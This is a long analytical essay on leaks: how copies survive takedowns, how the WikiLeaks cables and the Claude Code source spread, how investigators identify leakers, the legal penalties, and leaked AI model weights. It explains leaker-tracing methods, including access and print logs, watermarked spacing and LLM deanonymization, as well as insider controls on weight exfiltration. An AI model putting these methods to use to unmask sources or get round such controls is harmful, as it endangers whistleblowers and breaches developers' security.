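### How likely is one copy to survive?

Suppose a file has n copies and somebody removes each one with probability p, independently of the others. At least one copy then survives with probability 1 − pⁿ. If p is 0.99 and there are 500 copies, the chance that some copy survives is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99.3%, and on average five remain. With 69 copies, the chance is about 50%.

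The usual argument that nobody can take anything back from the internet depends heavily on the assumption that each copy is removed independently. If all 500 copies are on one website, and the website removes them all together with probability 0.99, the chance of survival is 1%. If they are on five such websites, with 100 copies each, the owner of the file has to obtain five decisions rather than 500, and the chance of survival is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%.

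GitHub, the largest website for sharing code, hosts many copies of leaked software and often removes them in bulk. TorrentFreak's *GitHub Reports DMCA Takedown Record and Surging Anti-Circumvention Claims* reports that in 2025 the site processed 2,661 copyright notices and removed 47,228 repositories, or project folders, about 18 per notice. August and November accounted for nearly half of the total, probably because of a few complaints against projects that many people had copied. A single takedown also caused most of the increase from 6,358 removals in the second half of 2023 to 18,472 in the first half of 2024, according to GitHub's *The nuances and challenges of moderating a code collaboration platform*.

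However, the formula gives every copy the same chance of removal. A copy on an unplugged drive has a p close to zero, so one such copy almost guarantees that the file survives, even if the other 499 are removed and no website still hosts it.

### Why many torrents die

Most torrents disappear because people stop sharing them. Kaune and colleagues found that 38% became unavailable within a month. Murai and colleagues checked about 130,000 torrents with at least one seeder on a popular search site in November 2011 and found that 58% had fewer than five members and 73% fewer than ten.

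A small swarm can easily lose pieces of a file once its last seeder leaves. If each remaining member of the swarm for the 130-gigabyte file has a random half of the 7,749 pieces, the chance that none of five members has a particular piece is 1 in 32. About 242 pieces would then be missing, and nobody could finish the download. With 20 members, the chance is about one in a million, so they almost certainly have the complete file between them. This fits the measurements, in which the remaining members could not rebuild the file in 86% of the torrents that lost their seeders. The exceptions tended to have large, stable swarms.

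Downloaders who get stuck often give up, which makes things worse for the rest. Kaune and colleagues estimated that people would have to seed ten times as long as they did for torrents to be available 99% of the time.

They also found that the file came back in 64% of torrents, usually because an earlier seeder had reconnected. So a dead torrent is weak evidence that a secret is safe again. Former downloaders may still have the file, and anyone who cares enough can ask around for it. These figures are old and come mainly from entertainment such as films and music. A famous leak would attract more people at first, and some of them would keep it for political reasons, but a dull archive could easily die out too.

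Releasing everything in one torrent may help the less interesting files survive. *An Empirical Study on Content Bundling in BitTorrent Swarming System* (2010) describes combining several files in one swarm as a promising way to keep unpopular ones available. A mass disclosure is usually a bundle, and people who download it for one sensational document will share the others too, unless they choose to download only part of the torrent.

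### Cutting off WikiLeaks

WikiLeaks began publishing the State Department's cables on 28 November 2010, and attackers immediately flooded its website with traffic. WikiLeaks moved the site to servers rented from Amazon. Amazon stopped hosting it on 1 December, after Senator Joe Lieberman's staff had asked the company about it, and said that WikiLeaks had broken its terms of service. The next day EveryDNS, which directed visitors from wikileaks.org to the right server, also withdrew, saying the attacks threatened its other customers. Within about a week, PayPal, Mastercard and Visa had stopped handling donations to WikiLeaks.

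A few private companies, some under political pressure, did more to interrupt publication than the 1971 injunctions had. They acted without a court order, and WikiLeaks had little chance to argue its case.

The site was back within hours under a Swiss address. WikiLeaks then asked supporters to give it access to a folder on their web servers, and copied the whole site into each one. About a week after the appeal, more than 1,000 of these mirrors were running. They belonged to different people and used different hosting companies in different countries, so removing one did not affect the others. The mirrors were much closer to the independence that the survival formula assumes than a thousand copies on GitHub would be.

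The mirrors protected only what WikiLeaks had already published, which was then less than 1% of the cables. WikiLeaks said the payment companies' blockade cost it 95% of its revenue, which the mirrors could not replace. In October 2011, it suspended publishing to concentrate on raising funds.

### The password in the book

The other 99% of the cables came out by accident. In the summer of 2010, Assange gave David Leigh, an editor at the Guardian, an encrypted file containing all of them, together with the password. Leigh says he understood that the arrangement was temporary. In February 2011 he and his colleague Luke Harding published a book about WikiLeaks that printed the password in full.

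The password to an encrypted file can't be temporary, because software turns it into a key that opens every copy of the file forever. An online account can have a temporary password because the company that runs it checks each login and can refuse the old password. WikiLeaks could have encrypted a new copy with a new password, but the old password would still have opened the copies already in circulation.

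Copies of the encrypted file were in circulation. According to Der Spiegel, it had stayed in an obscure folder on WikiLeaks' server, and supporters included it in a public archive of the site's contents around the end of 2010. Few people noticed it, because an encrypted file looks like random data and this one had an uninformative name. For months, the file and its password were both public, but almost nobody knew they belonged together.

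On 25 August 2011 the German weekly Der Freitag reported that it had found the file and that the password was available, without saying where. Others soon found the password. The leak site Cryptome posted the decrypted cables around 1 September, and on 2 September WikiLeaks itself published all 251,287, with the names of informants and activists still in them. Its newspaper partners condemned the decision. WikiLeaks answered that hostile governments could already read the file, so the people named in it needed to see it too.

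This argument is partly right, since a foreign intelligence service could easily have used the file by then. But a searchable website is also useful to a local police chief or an angry neighbour, who would probably not have decrypted a large database. The harm from a leak depends on how easily people can use it as well as on whether it is available.

Neither Assange's mistake nor Leigh's would have done any harm without the other. Together they show that a file can be copied long before its contents are disclosed. By the time anyone had a reason to remove this one, strangers had held copies for months and only had to match them with the password. WikiLeaks had already used the same mechanism on purpose. In July 2010 it posted a large encrypted file named "insurance", which supporters downloaded without knowing what was in it. The implied threat was that WikiLeaks would release the password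 if anyone moved against it.

### The Claude Code exposure

In a more recent case, which involved no leaker, Anthropic accidentally included a debugging file in version 2.1.88 of Claude Code, released on 31 March 2026. Axios reported that the file led to an archive of the full source code on Anthropic's cloud storage. The archive contained about 512,000 lines in 1,900 files. Chaofan Shou, an intern at a blockchain company, posted the link on X, and people were copying the code to GitHub within hours. Anthropic called the incident a packaging mistake caused by human error and said it had exposed no sensitive customer data.

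Anthropic withdrew the release and sent GitHub a takedown notice under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). This American law protects websites from liability for their users' copyright infringement if they remove material when the copyright owner complains. The notice targeted the repository nirholas/claude-code and its forks, which are copies under other users' accounts. GitHub keeps track of which repositories are forks of which.

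GitHub's *A Better DMCA Process* (2014) announced that a takedown notice against one repository would not affect its forks unless the notice explicitly included them. Anthropic's notice covered the forks because Anthropic stated in it that most of them infringed as much as the original. According to PiunikaWeb (2026), GitHub then disabled the entire network of more than 8,100 repositories.

That number seems too high as a count of leaked copies removed, though it is often cited as one. The repository in the notice belonged to the same network as Anthropic's own public Claude Code repository, so the takedown also removed the forks of developers who had copied only what Anthropic had meant to publish. One developer's fork contained only skills, examples and documentation. Anthropic retracted most of the notice the next day. AkitaOnRails' *Claude Code's Source Code Leaked. Here's What We Found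 Inside* (2026) reports that only the named repository and 96 forks stayed down, about 1% of the original total. Anthropic told TechCrunch, in a statement quoted by Analytics Insight, that the takedown had "reached more repositories than intended".

The number of real copies is unclear. *Inside Claude Code* says that people forked the code more than 40,000 times before its removal, while Trend Micro's *Weaponizing Trust Signals* (2026) describes mirrors in thousands of repositories. Some counts may include projects that contained no leaked code. But IBTimes UK's *'More Open Than OpenAI'* (2026) reported on 1 April that the source was still available in several places, including GitLawb, a decentralised code-sharing service that is much harder to reach with a legal notice.

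Takedowns had even less effect on the rewrites. Sigrid Jin, a Korean developer, used an AI tool to translate the code into Python and published the result as Claw-Code. By 2 April nearly 143,000 GitHub users had bookmarked it, and it had more than 101,000 forks. Copyright protects code as written but not the ideas behind it, so some commentators concluded at once that Anthropic had no copyright claim against the new version.

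AkitaOnRails is more doubtful, probably rightly. In a traditional "clean room" rewrite, one team studies the original and describes what it does. A second team, which has never seen the original, then builds a new program from the description. According to Claw-Code's own documentation, its developers studied the leaked source directly and compared their version with it. A court might still find that they copied only ideas, but that would take a lawsuit, and the ideas had already spread to anyone who wanted them.

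### What takedowns still achieve

Takedowns can make casual access harder. PiunikaWeb found that direct copies of the Claude Code source were harder to find by 1 April, though determined people could still get them. Many people will click on a link but won't search an unfamiliar network for a file that may be fake.

People who keep looking despite the inconvenience may also encounter malware. According to Trend Micro, criminals were offering malware disguised as the leaked source within 24 hours, and some of their pages appeared near the top of Google's results. The company found 104 repositories with related keywords created in the week after the leak, and confirmed that two of them distributed malware. When a well-known copy disappears, readers lose a version that others have already examined and may end up with an unsafe one.

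Copyright also restricts commercial use, through the threat of lawsuits as well as takedowns. An anonymous hobbyist running leaked software at home has little to fear, but a company that builds a product on it risks being sued and has to hide what it is doing from customers, investors and any employee who might leak the secret. The risk is smaller for a rival in another country, where Anthropic would struggle to enforce a judgment.

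A DMCA takedown works only if the material is copyrighted and the host cooperates. The State Department could not have used the DMCA against the cables, because American law gives no copyright to works of the federal government. Hosts may also become a little less cooperative. On 25 March 2026, six days before the Claude Code leak, the US Supreme Court ruled in *Cox v. Sony* that an internet provider is not liable merely because some of its customers infringe copyright. GitHub had argued for this outcome and called it a "landmark victory", but TorrentFreak doesn't expect GitHub's takedown policy to change fundamentally.

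Delay may be the most valuable effect of takedowns, because many secrets become less important with time. Source code for a product that changes every few days is soon out of date, although the plans it reveals may stay relevant for longer. A few months can give people named in a file enough time to get out of danger, which is also a reason for a leaker to wait before doing something irreversible. Slow publication and an unnoticed password, rather than takedowns, caused the nine-month gap between the first cables and the full release, but the State Department used the time. By January 2011 it had warned several hundred people whom the cables might endanger and had helped a few of them move somewhere safer.

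## How leakers are identified and punished

An organisation that can't get a leaked file back can still look for the person who released it. Investigators begin with everyone who had access to the material and use the organisation's own records to shorten the list, so they rarely have to break the encryption used to send the file.

### From 2,000 suspects to five

Suppose 2,000 people can log in to a ministry's document system, and one of them sends a newspaper 300 files. Even if the submission system works perfectly and the newspaper protects its source, the ministry learns which files leaked, because a reporter has to describe them when asking for comment.

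According to the ministry's access records, 40 employees opened files from all three projects in the leak. Its copying records list 12 of them as having printed or downloaded many files this year. Only five of the 12 did much copying between 3 March, the date of the newest leaked file, and 20 March, when the reporter called.

| Evidence | Remaining suspects | Chance that a random accusation is right |
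|---|---|---|
| Could log in | 2,000 | 0.05% |
| Opened files from all three projects | 40 | 2.5% |
| Copied a large number of files | 12 | 8.3% |
| Copied them between 3 and 20 March | 5 | 20% |

The ministry did all this without looking at any internet traffic. Roth, Güldenring and colleagues (2013), in *A Secure Submission System for Online Whistleblowing Platforms*, proposed hiding submissions in the traffic from online advertisements, so that watching the whole network would not make anyone more likely to suspect the source. No channel can do better than that, but each of the five would still have the same 20% chance of being the source.

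An archive helps investigators narrow down suspects more than a single document does, because they can look for people who opened every leaked file. Suppose an organization has 2,000 staff and a random tenth of them open any given file. About 200 people will have opened one leaked file and about 20 will have opened two, but the expected number who opened five is only 2,000 × 0.1⁵ = 0.02. In practice, colleagues on the same project read the same files, so the number of suspects falls more slowly. But if a leak combines files from unrelated projects, very few people will have opened them all.

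The last column of the table assumes that the source is still on the list, but gaps in the records could have removed the leaker. If the leaker has a 95% chance of passing the access check, 80% of passing the copying check and 90% of passing the date check, the chance that the leaker is among the five is 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.9, or 68%. Each of the five then has about a 14% chance of being the source.

Suppose one of the five once emailed the newspaper from a work computer. If half of all leakers leave a trace like that and only 2% of other employees do, then by Bayes' rule the email raises the chance that this person is the source to about 85%. That justifies an interview, but about one in seven accusations based on such evidence would be wrong.

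### Four cases

Reality Winner worked for a contractor at a National Security Agency (NSA) site in Georgia. In May 2017 she printed a top-secret report on Russian interference in the 2016 election and mailed it to The Intercept. The news outlet gave the NSA a copy when asking about the story. *Affidavit in Support of Application for Arrest Warrant*, by the FBI agent Garrick (2017), describes the search for the source. The pages looked folded, which suggested that someone had printed them and carried them out of the building. Six people had printed the report, and only Winner's desk computer had traces of email contact with The Intercept. She confessed on 3 June, two days after the FBI learned of the leak.

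The emails were apparently about a podcast, not the report. The agency could find Winner without the tiny yellow dots that some colour printers add to each page, though many accounts say the dots gave her away. The Intercept's published copy did have the dots, but Garrick doesn't mention them.

In April 2016, CIA programmer Joshua Schulte used a hidden administrator session to copy a complete archive of the agency's hacking tools from its backups, according to the Justice Department's *Former CIA Officer Joshua Adam Schulte Sentenced To 40 Years In Prison*. He deleted hundreds of log files and sent the archive to WikiLeaks from home, using Tor and other software that WikiLeaks recommended. WikiLeaks began publishing in March 2017, and the FBI interviewed Schulte and searched his apartment that month. It is unclear exactly how he first came under suspicion, but his managers had caught him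 restoring his own administrator rights shortly before the theft and had warned him, which presumably made him a leading suspect.

Jack Teixeira, an Air National Guardsman in Massachusetts, posted hundreds of pages of intelligence, much of it about the war in Ukraine, to a group of friends on the chat service Discord instead of going to a publisher. Other users spread it further. Richer, Tucker and Merchant report in *Suspect in military documents leak appears in court* (2023) that another user told the FBI that the poster called himself Jack, claimed to be in the Air National Guard and seemed to live in Massachusetts. Discord's billing records then helped agents find him. On the day the New York Times broke the story, he had searched a classified system for the word "leak". His superiors had twice warned him about his interest in intelligence unrelated to his job, according to the Justice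 Department's *Former Air National Guardsman Sentenced to 15 Years in Prison*.

The most recent of the four cases concerns Aurelio Perez-Lugones, a contractor in Maryland who looked after classified computer systems. Prosecutors say he gave secret reports to Hannah Natanson, a Washington Post reporter, between October 2025 and January 2026. WMAR reports that he has pleaded not guilty.

In *Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41 for Warrants*, FBI agent Johnson (2026) matched three printouts to articles the Post published three to six days later. One printout was a screenshot of a report that ended with four bullet points. Perez-Lugones had cropped the image so that one bullet point was illegible, and the Post quoted the other three. This match is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a reporter who had the full report and left out one bullet point at random would omit the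 same one a quarter of the time. Combined with the dates, it is much stronger.

Perez-Lugones and Natanson used Signal and set their messages to delete after a day. But when agents stopped him on 8 January, he unlocked his phone and let them search it, and that day's messages were still there. Hundreds of government employees had contacted Natanson on Signal, so a list of her contacts would have done little to identify him, but presumably far fewer people had printed those reports.

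| Leaker | Material | Channel | Main evidence | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality Winner | One NSA report | Post | Print records and emails to the news outlet | 63 months |
| Joshua Schulte | The CIA's archive of hacking tools | WikiLeaks, through Tor | A reconstruction of what he did on the CIA's network | 40 years, including for child pornography |
| Jack Teixeira | Hundreds of pages of intelligence | Discord | Another user's account and Discord's billing records | 15 years |
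| Aurelio Perez-Lugones (alleged) | Material behind at least five articles | Signal | Print records and messages on his phone | None; pleaded not guilty |

As far as public records show, investigators didn't break Tor or Signal in any of these cases. Only Schulte's leak was a mass disclosure, and he doesn't seem to have acted on principle. Prosecutors said that he wanted revenge on the CIA and that Teixeira wanted to impress his friends. Winner's motives were more principled, and Perez-Lugones's may have been too. CP24's *Possible leaker to Washington Post told officers he 'mishandled classified information'* (2026) quotes a prosecutor who said Perez-Lugones was angry about "recent government activity".

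### Snowden and John Doe

Edward Snowden, a contractor for the NSA in Hawaii, chose to be identified. He first contacted the journalist Glenn Greenwald, who found encrypted email too much trouble. He then contacted the film-maker Laura Poitras, who brought Greenwald in. In May 2013 Snowden flew to Hong Kong to meet them. The Guardian published the first story, about the bulk collection of Americans' phone records, on 5 June. Four days later Snowden gave his name in a video on the newspaper's website.

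Snowden came forward voluntarily, saying he had done nothing wrong and didn't want to hide. He also wanted to spare his colleagues an investigation. Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues say his knowledge of surveillance let him choose when to come forward, and note that he was one of tens of thousands of NSA technical staff. He probably couldn't have waited long, though. The government had started looking for him before the first story appeared, because he had not come back from medical leave.

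Prosecutors charged Snowden with theft and two violations of the Espionage Act. He got as far as Moscow, where Russia gave him asylum and, in 2022, citizenship. Exile has kept him out of prison for more than thirteen years, which anonymity probably could not have done. It is still unclear how many documents he took. A congressional committee put the number at 1.5 million, but Snowden disputes the official estimates, and journalists who worked on the files have described a much smaller archive.

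John Doe, the source of the Panama Papers, has stayed anonymous since 2015 or earlier. In a 2022 interview with Der Spiegel, Doe expressed fear of the Russian government. Mossack Fonseca, the law firm whose files were leaked, said that outsiders had hacked it. If so, investigators could not have found Doe by narrowing down a list of employees. If Doe was an insider, the firm may have kept poor records, and it had less power to investigate than the NSA does. The case is therefore weak evidence of how likely a government employee who leaks is to be identified.

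### How many leakers escape?

Court records include only the leakers who were identified, so a table of prosecutions makes detection look more certain than it is. It also makes leakers look more careless than they are, because careless people are easier to catch.

Steven Aftergood, who studied government secrecy at the Federation of American Scientists, reported in 2010 that intelligence agencies had referred 183 leaks to the Justice Department over five years. The FBI opened 26 investigations and identified 14 suspects. Agencies referred more than 200 leaks in 2017 and 2018. U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *DOD contractor charged with leaking classified documents to reporter* (2026) counts only eight people charged with leaking to the press during President Trump's first term.

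These figures suggest that most people who leak a secret to a reporter go unpunished. They are a poor guide to mass disclosure because many of the referrals probably concerned a few sentences in a news story. But some people behind mass disclosures have also avoided punishment, including the Shadow Brokers, who released a collection of NSA hacking tools in 2016 and 2017. Nobody has publicly identified them, and they may have been insiders, foreign spies or both.

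Investigators can fail to identify a leaker even when few people had access to the document. In May 2022 Politico published a draft of the US Supreme Court's decision on abortion. The court's marshal found that 82 employees, as well as the justices, had access to the draft. Her team interviewed 97 employees and examined phones, laptops and printer logs, but couldn't name the leaker. Some employees admitted telling their spouses about the draft, so the possible sources weren't limited to people with official access.

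### Recognising a writer

A source who writes a cover note or chats with a reporter also leaves a sample of text. To identify the writer, an expert once had to compare writing by hand or build a statistical model of each suspect's style. Language models can now do much of this work, mostly by using details people reveal about their lives.

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) tried to match people across two sets of online profiles. A language model extracted clues from each person's posts, such as a job, a city or a hobby. A search program then found the most similar profiles in the other set, and a model compared the best candidates and decided whether any was a match. In one test the team linked accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum, to LinkedIn profiles. In others they matched two halves of the same person's Reddit activity.

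In the best result, the system identified 68 of every 100 people correctly and seven or eight incorrectly, so 90% of its matches were right. The best older method identified almost nobody at that level of accuracy.

For the LinkedIn test, the researchers chose people who had publicly linked their accounts, because they needed to know the right answers. Such people are probably easier to identify than someone who is trying to hide. They had also written many posts, whereas a leaker may write a single page.

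Tianshi Li of Northeastern University tested shorter texts in 2026, using interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published in December 2025 with the names removed. Ordinary language models with web search linked six of 24 interviews to particular scientific papers, and so to their authors. That is a high rate for a single conversation, although scientists publish detailed descriptions of their work and most employees do not.

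An employer may find it easier to identify a leaker by writing style, because it already has a short list of suspects and years of their emails. But a similar style is weak evidence on its own, since an employee who leaked nothing could well write like the leaker.

The lower cost of text analysis may matter more than its accuracy. In a game-theory model by Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues, a powerful opponent decides whether unmasking a source is worth the expense. Cheaper analysis would make unmasking worthwhile in cases that employers used to ignore. Employers also don't need a conviction to punish someone. British construction firms secretly shared a blacklist of more than 3,000 people, including whistleblowers and workers who had complained about safety. Over 40 firms paid £3,000 a year each to use it.

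### The Espionage Act

American prosecutors usually charge people who leak military or intelligence secrets under the Espionage Act of 1917. Section 793(e), which they used against Winner and Perez-Lugones, covers anyone who holds national defence material without authorisation and wilfully gives it to a person not entitled to receive it. If the material is information, the leaker must also have had reason to believe that it could harm the United States or help "any foreign nation", but courts have generally not applied this requirement to documents. Each count carries up to ten years in prison.

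The US Espionage Act doesn't distinguish between selling a secret to a foreign spy and giving it to a newspaper. It also has no public-interest defence, so a defendant can't win by proving that the material exposed a crime or that its release did more good than harm. Judges usually keep such arguments from the jury. At Daniel Ellsberg's trial in 1973, the judge would not let him explain why he had copied the Pentagon Papers.

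Opponents of a public-interest defence mainly argue that millions of Americans hold security clearances, and each could leak secrets and gamble on a jury agreeing with them later. Supporters reply that the government classifies far too much, including evidence of its own crimes, and that a jury could still convict someone who released secrets recklessly. At present, a judge can consider motive only at sentencing. Federal law protects some employees who take a complaint to an inspector general or to Congress, but not those who take classified files to the press.

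Sentences for leakers vary widely. Terry Albury, an FBI agent who gave The Intercept documents about surveillance, got 48 months, and Winner got 63 months in a plea deal, according to Burgess, who advises organisations on insider threats. Chelsea Manning got 35 years. Schulte got 40 years, which the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press describes in *A record sentence in the 'Vault 7' leak case* as the longest sentence for an unauthorised disclosure outside traditional spying. Most of it was for the leak, but the total also covers child pornography offences.

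ABC News' *Ex-Trump adviser John Bolton sentenced to 6 months over classified docs* (2026) reports that Bolton, a former national security adviser to President Trump, was sentenced to only six months on 4 December 2026. He had pleaded guilty to one count of keeping national defence information, in a deal that settled all 18 charges. His case did not involve publishing an archive, so his sentence is a poor guide to what a mass leaker could expect.

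### Assange's plea

The Espionage Act's wording isn't limited to insiders, so it could also cover a publisher, although no American court has convicted a traditional newspaper under it. British police arrested Julian Assange in 2019, and American prosecutors tested the act's reach by charging him with 17 counts under it. They also charged him with one count of conspiring to break into a computer. All the charges related to Manning's leak.

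After 62 months in a London prison, Assange took a plea deal. In June 2024, at a federal court on the Pacific island of Saipan, he pleaded guilty to one count of conspiring to obtain and disclose national defence information. He told the judge that he had been working as a journalist and had thought the First Amendment protected him, but accepted that such a case would be hard to win. She sentenced him to the time he had already served, and he flew home to Australia.

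Assange's guilty plea does not bind other courts, because no judge had to rule on whether the First Amendment protects what he did, but future prosecutors can still point to it. The government had argued that Assange was no journalist, partly because he allegedly offered to help Manning crack a password. Yet prosecutors dropped the hacking charge in the deal and kept the one for obtaining and disclosing documents, which is closer to what national security reporters do. A small publisher without a newspaper's lawyers may therefore decide not to risk publishing leaked documents.

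### Searches and subpoenas

The government more often treats a journalist as a source of evidence. In April 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi withdrew a Biden-era policy that had largely stopped prosecutors from seizing reporters' records in leak cases. The replacement rules still require prosecutors to try other methods first.

On 14 January 2026, FBI agents searched Natanson's home and took six devices, including her phone and a smart watch. It was the first such search in a national security leak case, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *In the matter of the search of the real property and premises* (2026). Johnson had argued that the devices might hold classified material that the Post had not yet published. emptywheel's *In indictment of Aurelio Perez-Lugones, DOJ proves it didn't need to search* (2026) counters that agents already had the messages from Perez-Lugones's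 own phone. The search does seem to have been unnecessary for proving the case against him, but those messages don't show what else was on Natanson's devices.

Other sources were at risk because the government could find them while looking for evidence about Perez-Lugones. In February a magistrate judge ruled that the court would examine the devices itself, because letting the Justice Department do it would put a fox in charge of "the Washington Post's henhouse". A second judge upheld the ruling in May, holding that the Privacy Protection Act, which limits searches for journalists' material, barred the government from searching the protected files.

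Prosecutors also tried to make reporters testify. In June, the Justice Department withdrew subpoenas to journalists at the Post and the Wall Street Journal without a public explanation, according to Richer and Tucker's *Justice Department withdraws subpoenas that sought reporters' grand jury testimony, sources say* (2026). In July, the New York Times reported security concerns about President Trump's new plane, a gift from Qatar. NPR's *Justice Dept. drops 'New York Times' subpoenas under pressure from judge* (2026) reports that prosecutors issued subpoenas two days after the first story.

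Officials wanted phone records as well as testimony. *Officials sought phone records of NYT journalists and their relatives* (Tucker and Noveck, 2026) reports that two of the requests went back to 1 January, six months before the stories. The Times accused the government of fishing for sources without a serious investigation of its own. Jay Clayton, the US attorney in Manhattan, had told senators that his office had followed the rules and taken the least intrusive steps possible.

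Judge Arun Subramanian sided with the Times. He told the government's lawyers that subpoenas to journalists should be "the last step", and they withdrew the subpoenas. The Justice Department gave a quite different account in a statement quoted in *Government withdraws subpoenas of 3 reporters for The New York Times* (Sisak, Tucker and Neumeister, 2026). It said that the judge had threatened its attorneys with sanctions and kept them from presenting their "meticulous" investigation, which it said would continue.

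A newspaper can fight a subpoena only if it knows about it. In November 2025 prosecutors asked AT&T for the call records of Matthew Cole, a freelance reporter who had written for the Times about a failed commando raid in North Korea. His lawyers learned of the request only a year later, apparently because a secrecy order had expired. The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker, in *NY Times reporter has phone records targeted in ongoing leak investigation*, could not establish whether AT&T had complied. The government had also asked LinkedIn for information about Cole and four Times journalists, including their messages. SecureDrop's designers make newspapers own their servers to avoid this kind of secret request, but that doesn't protect records held by a reporter's phone company.

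### Company secrets

The Espionage Act doesn't usually apply to someone who leaks from a private company. The nearest equivalent is the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, which punishes the theft of trade secrets with up to 10 years in prison, or up to 15 if the thief means to benefit a foreign government. A trade secret is valuable information that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret, which would normally include source code and unreleased model weights. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing the company's AI trade secrets to benefit China.

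A leaker who acts on principle would be harder to prosecute. Unless a foreign government is involved, prosecutors have to prove that the thief intended someone other than the owner to benefit economically, and knew or intended that the owner would be harmed. Someone who gives a file to the whole world for nothing could argue that they didn't intend anyone to benefit economically. Prosecutors might answer that every competitor who downloads the file benefits, and that the leaker knew this. The company can also sue for damages under trade-secret law or for breach of a confidentiality agreement, without proving a crime.

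Since 2016, an exception in American trade-secret law has protected whistleblowers who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The exception doesn't cover giving the same file to a newspaper or uploading it to a website. California's newer AI law protects certain employees who warn the authorities or their managers about catastrophic risks, but it doesn't give them a right to publish company files.

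### How AI companies guard against insiders

AI companies are trying to make large leaks harder as well as punishing them. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced that it was requiring two people to authorise some kinds of access to its model weights. It also described limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. Because the weights are large files, these limits give security staff much longer to notice someone copying them. Anthropic didn't give the speed, but at one megabyte a second, a 140-gigabyte model would take 39 hours to copy and a 7.72-terabyte one about 89 days. Such a limit makes no difference to a file as small as a short memo.

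The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had put some of its technology on computers cut off from other networks, added fingerprint checks to certain rooms and blocked outside internet connections unless staff approved them. It also described "information tenting", in which only employees assigned to a project may know about it. Employees working on one model had to check that a colleague was inside the tent before discussing it in a shared office. Such restrictions are close to what Assange called the secrecy tax.

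Some employers mark each copy of a document so that they can trace it. Elon Musk said in 2022 that Tesla had once caught a leaker by sending everyone what looked like the same email, with a different pattern of one or two spaces between sentences in each copy. Each gap has two possible widths, so 11 gaps are enough to give 2,048 people a different version. A source who sends a publisher an exact reproduction of a marked copy can therefore reveal their identity.

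An employer can also dismiss people for sharing information, and needs far less proof than a criminal court would. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its rules on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

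The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. He said that talking to METR was part of his job. In a letter, the three also said they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

These accounts are hard to judge without knowing what information was exchanged and what the researchers had permission to share. If Korbak is right, the case concerns contact with an evaluator and is quite unlike an anonymous leak. OpenAI had a similar dispute in 2024 with Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher it dismissed for allegedly leaking. He said he had only sent a safety document to three outside researchers for comments. In both disputes, the company decided what counted as a leak, and the people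 involved were working under their own names.

An OpenAI engineer was arrested on the day of the October announcement, accused of hiding a recording device in a conference room used by executives. Limits on outgoing data would not have stopped such a device. TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested* (2026) reports that the company had found no sign that model weights were accessed. The engineer has pleaded not guilty, according to a November report by the Chinese news site Ifeng.

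## Leaked model weights

Leaked model weights are more like a leaked tool than a leaked document. The nearest precedent is the collection of NSA hacking tools that the Shadow Brokers released in 2016 and 2017. In May 2017, attackers used a tool released a month earlier to spread WannaCry, malicious software that locked computers around the world, including many in British hospitals. The public learned a little about the NSA from the tools, but most of the consequences came from people running them.

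### How weights differ from documents

Unlike an archive of documents, a weights file is close to useless unless it is complete. But anyone who gets the whole file has the result of the company's training, which can cost hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading model.

An editor can black out an informant's name because it appears in a particular place on a page, but a model's knowledge of how to make a nerve agent, for example, is spread across billions of numbers, and nobody knows how to find and delete it reliably. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) describe such knowledge as hard to remove or substantially change once a model has learned it. So although The New York Times could publish part of a diplomatic cable, an editor with a weights file has to publish the whole file or withhold it.

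Leaked weights also differ from most leaked documents, which have their effect when people read them, because a model can keep producing new output. It can write its millionth scam email as easily as its first. The person running it needs suitable hardware but doesn't have to understand how it works.

For someone who wants to expose wrongdoing, the main difference between weights and documents is that weights contain no memos, dates or names. People could test a leaked model for a dangerous ability that its developer had denied, or for passages from copyrighted books. But if the company offers the model to the public, they can already run many of these tests through its website. Evidence that managers ignored a warning would be in their emails, which are small enough to send easily through a newspaper's submission system.

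### NovelAI

NovelAI is a subscription service, run by the American company Anlatan, that generates stories and pictures. On 6 October 2022, a few days after the service launched its image generator, someone broke into its GitHub account and other code repositories. The stolen files included the generator's weights. Anlatan had built the generator by further training Stable Diffusion, a model whose weights were already public, on anime pictures.

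The files spread by torrent and through 4chan. *sdg FAQ*, an anonymous guide, points readers to a package that combined the model with a simple interface and ran offline on an Nvidia graphics card with 8 GB of memory. Many video game players already owned such a card. A single version of the model took up roughly 4 GB, small enough to fit on a DVD.

Hobbyists then blended the leaked weights with other models. If two models have the same structure, software can average their corresponding weights to produce a third model with some traits of both. Many popular anime models of the following year apparently derived partly from NovelAI's weights, and people used them without knowing or caring.

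Anlatan seems to have sent copyright complaints to Google. *anything-v3.0 DMCA著作権法侵害の疑い*, a discussion thread about one of those popular models, quotes complaints of 12 November 2022 about illegal distribution of the leaked checkpoint. Another user dismissed the thread as spam, but it cites entries in a public database of takedown notices. Google could only remove pages from its search results. Nobody has publicly identified the intruder, who gave no known motive.

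### LLaMA

On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with between 7 billion and 65 billion weights. Researchers could apply for access, and Meta sent a download link to those it approved. Six days after the announcement, according to Tech Newsday's *Meta’s LLaMA leaks* (2023), a user called llamanon posted a torrent on 4chan's technology board. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* calls this the first public leak of a major technology firm's proprietary AI model.

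Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher, described what happened next in an interview with The Verge, which he posted online as shawwn (2023). He said the torrent he was downloading would take more than 16 hours, and while he waited he looked through the files that had already arrived. One contained the download link Meta had sent to the leaker. The link still worked, and it was about twenty times as fast as the torrent because the files came straight from Meta's servers.

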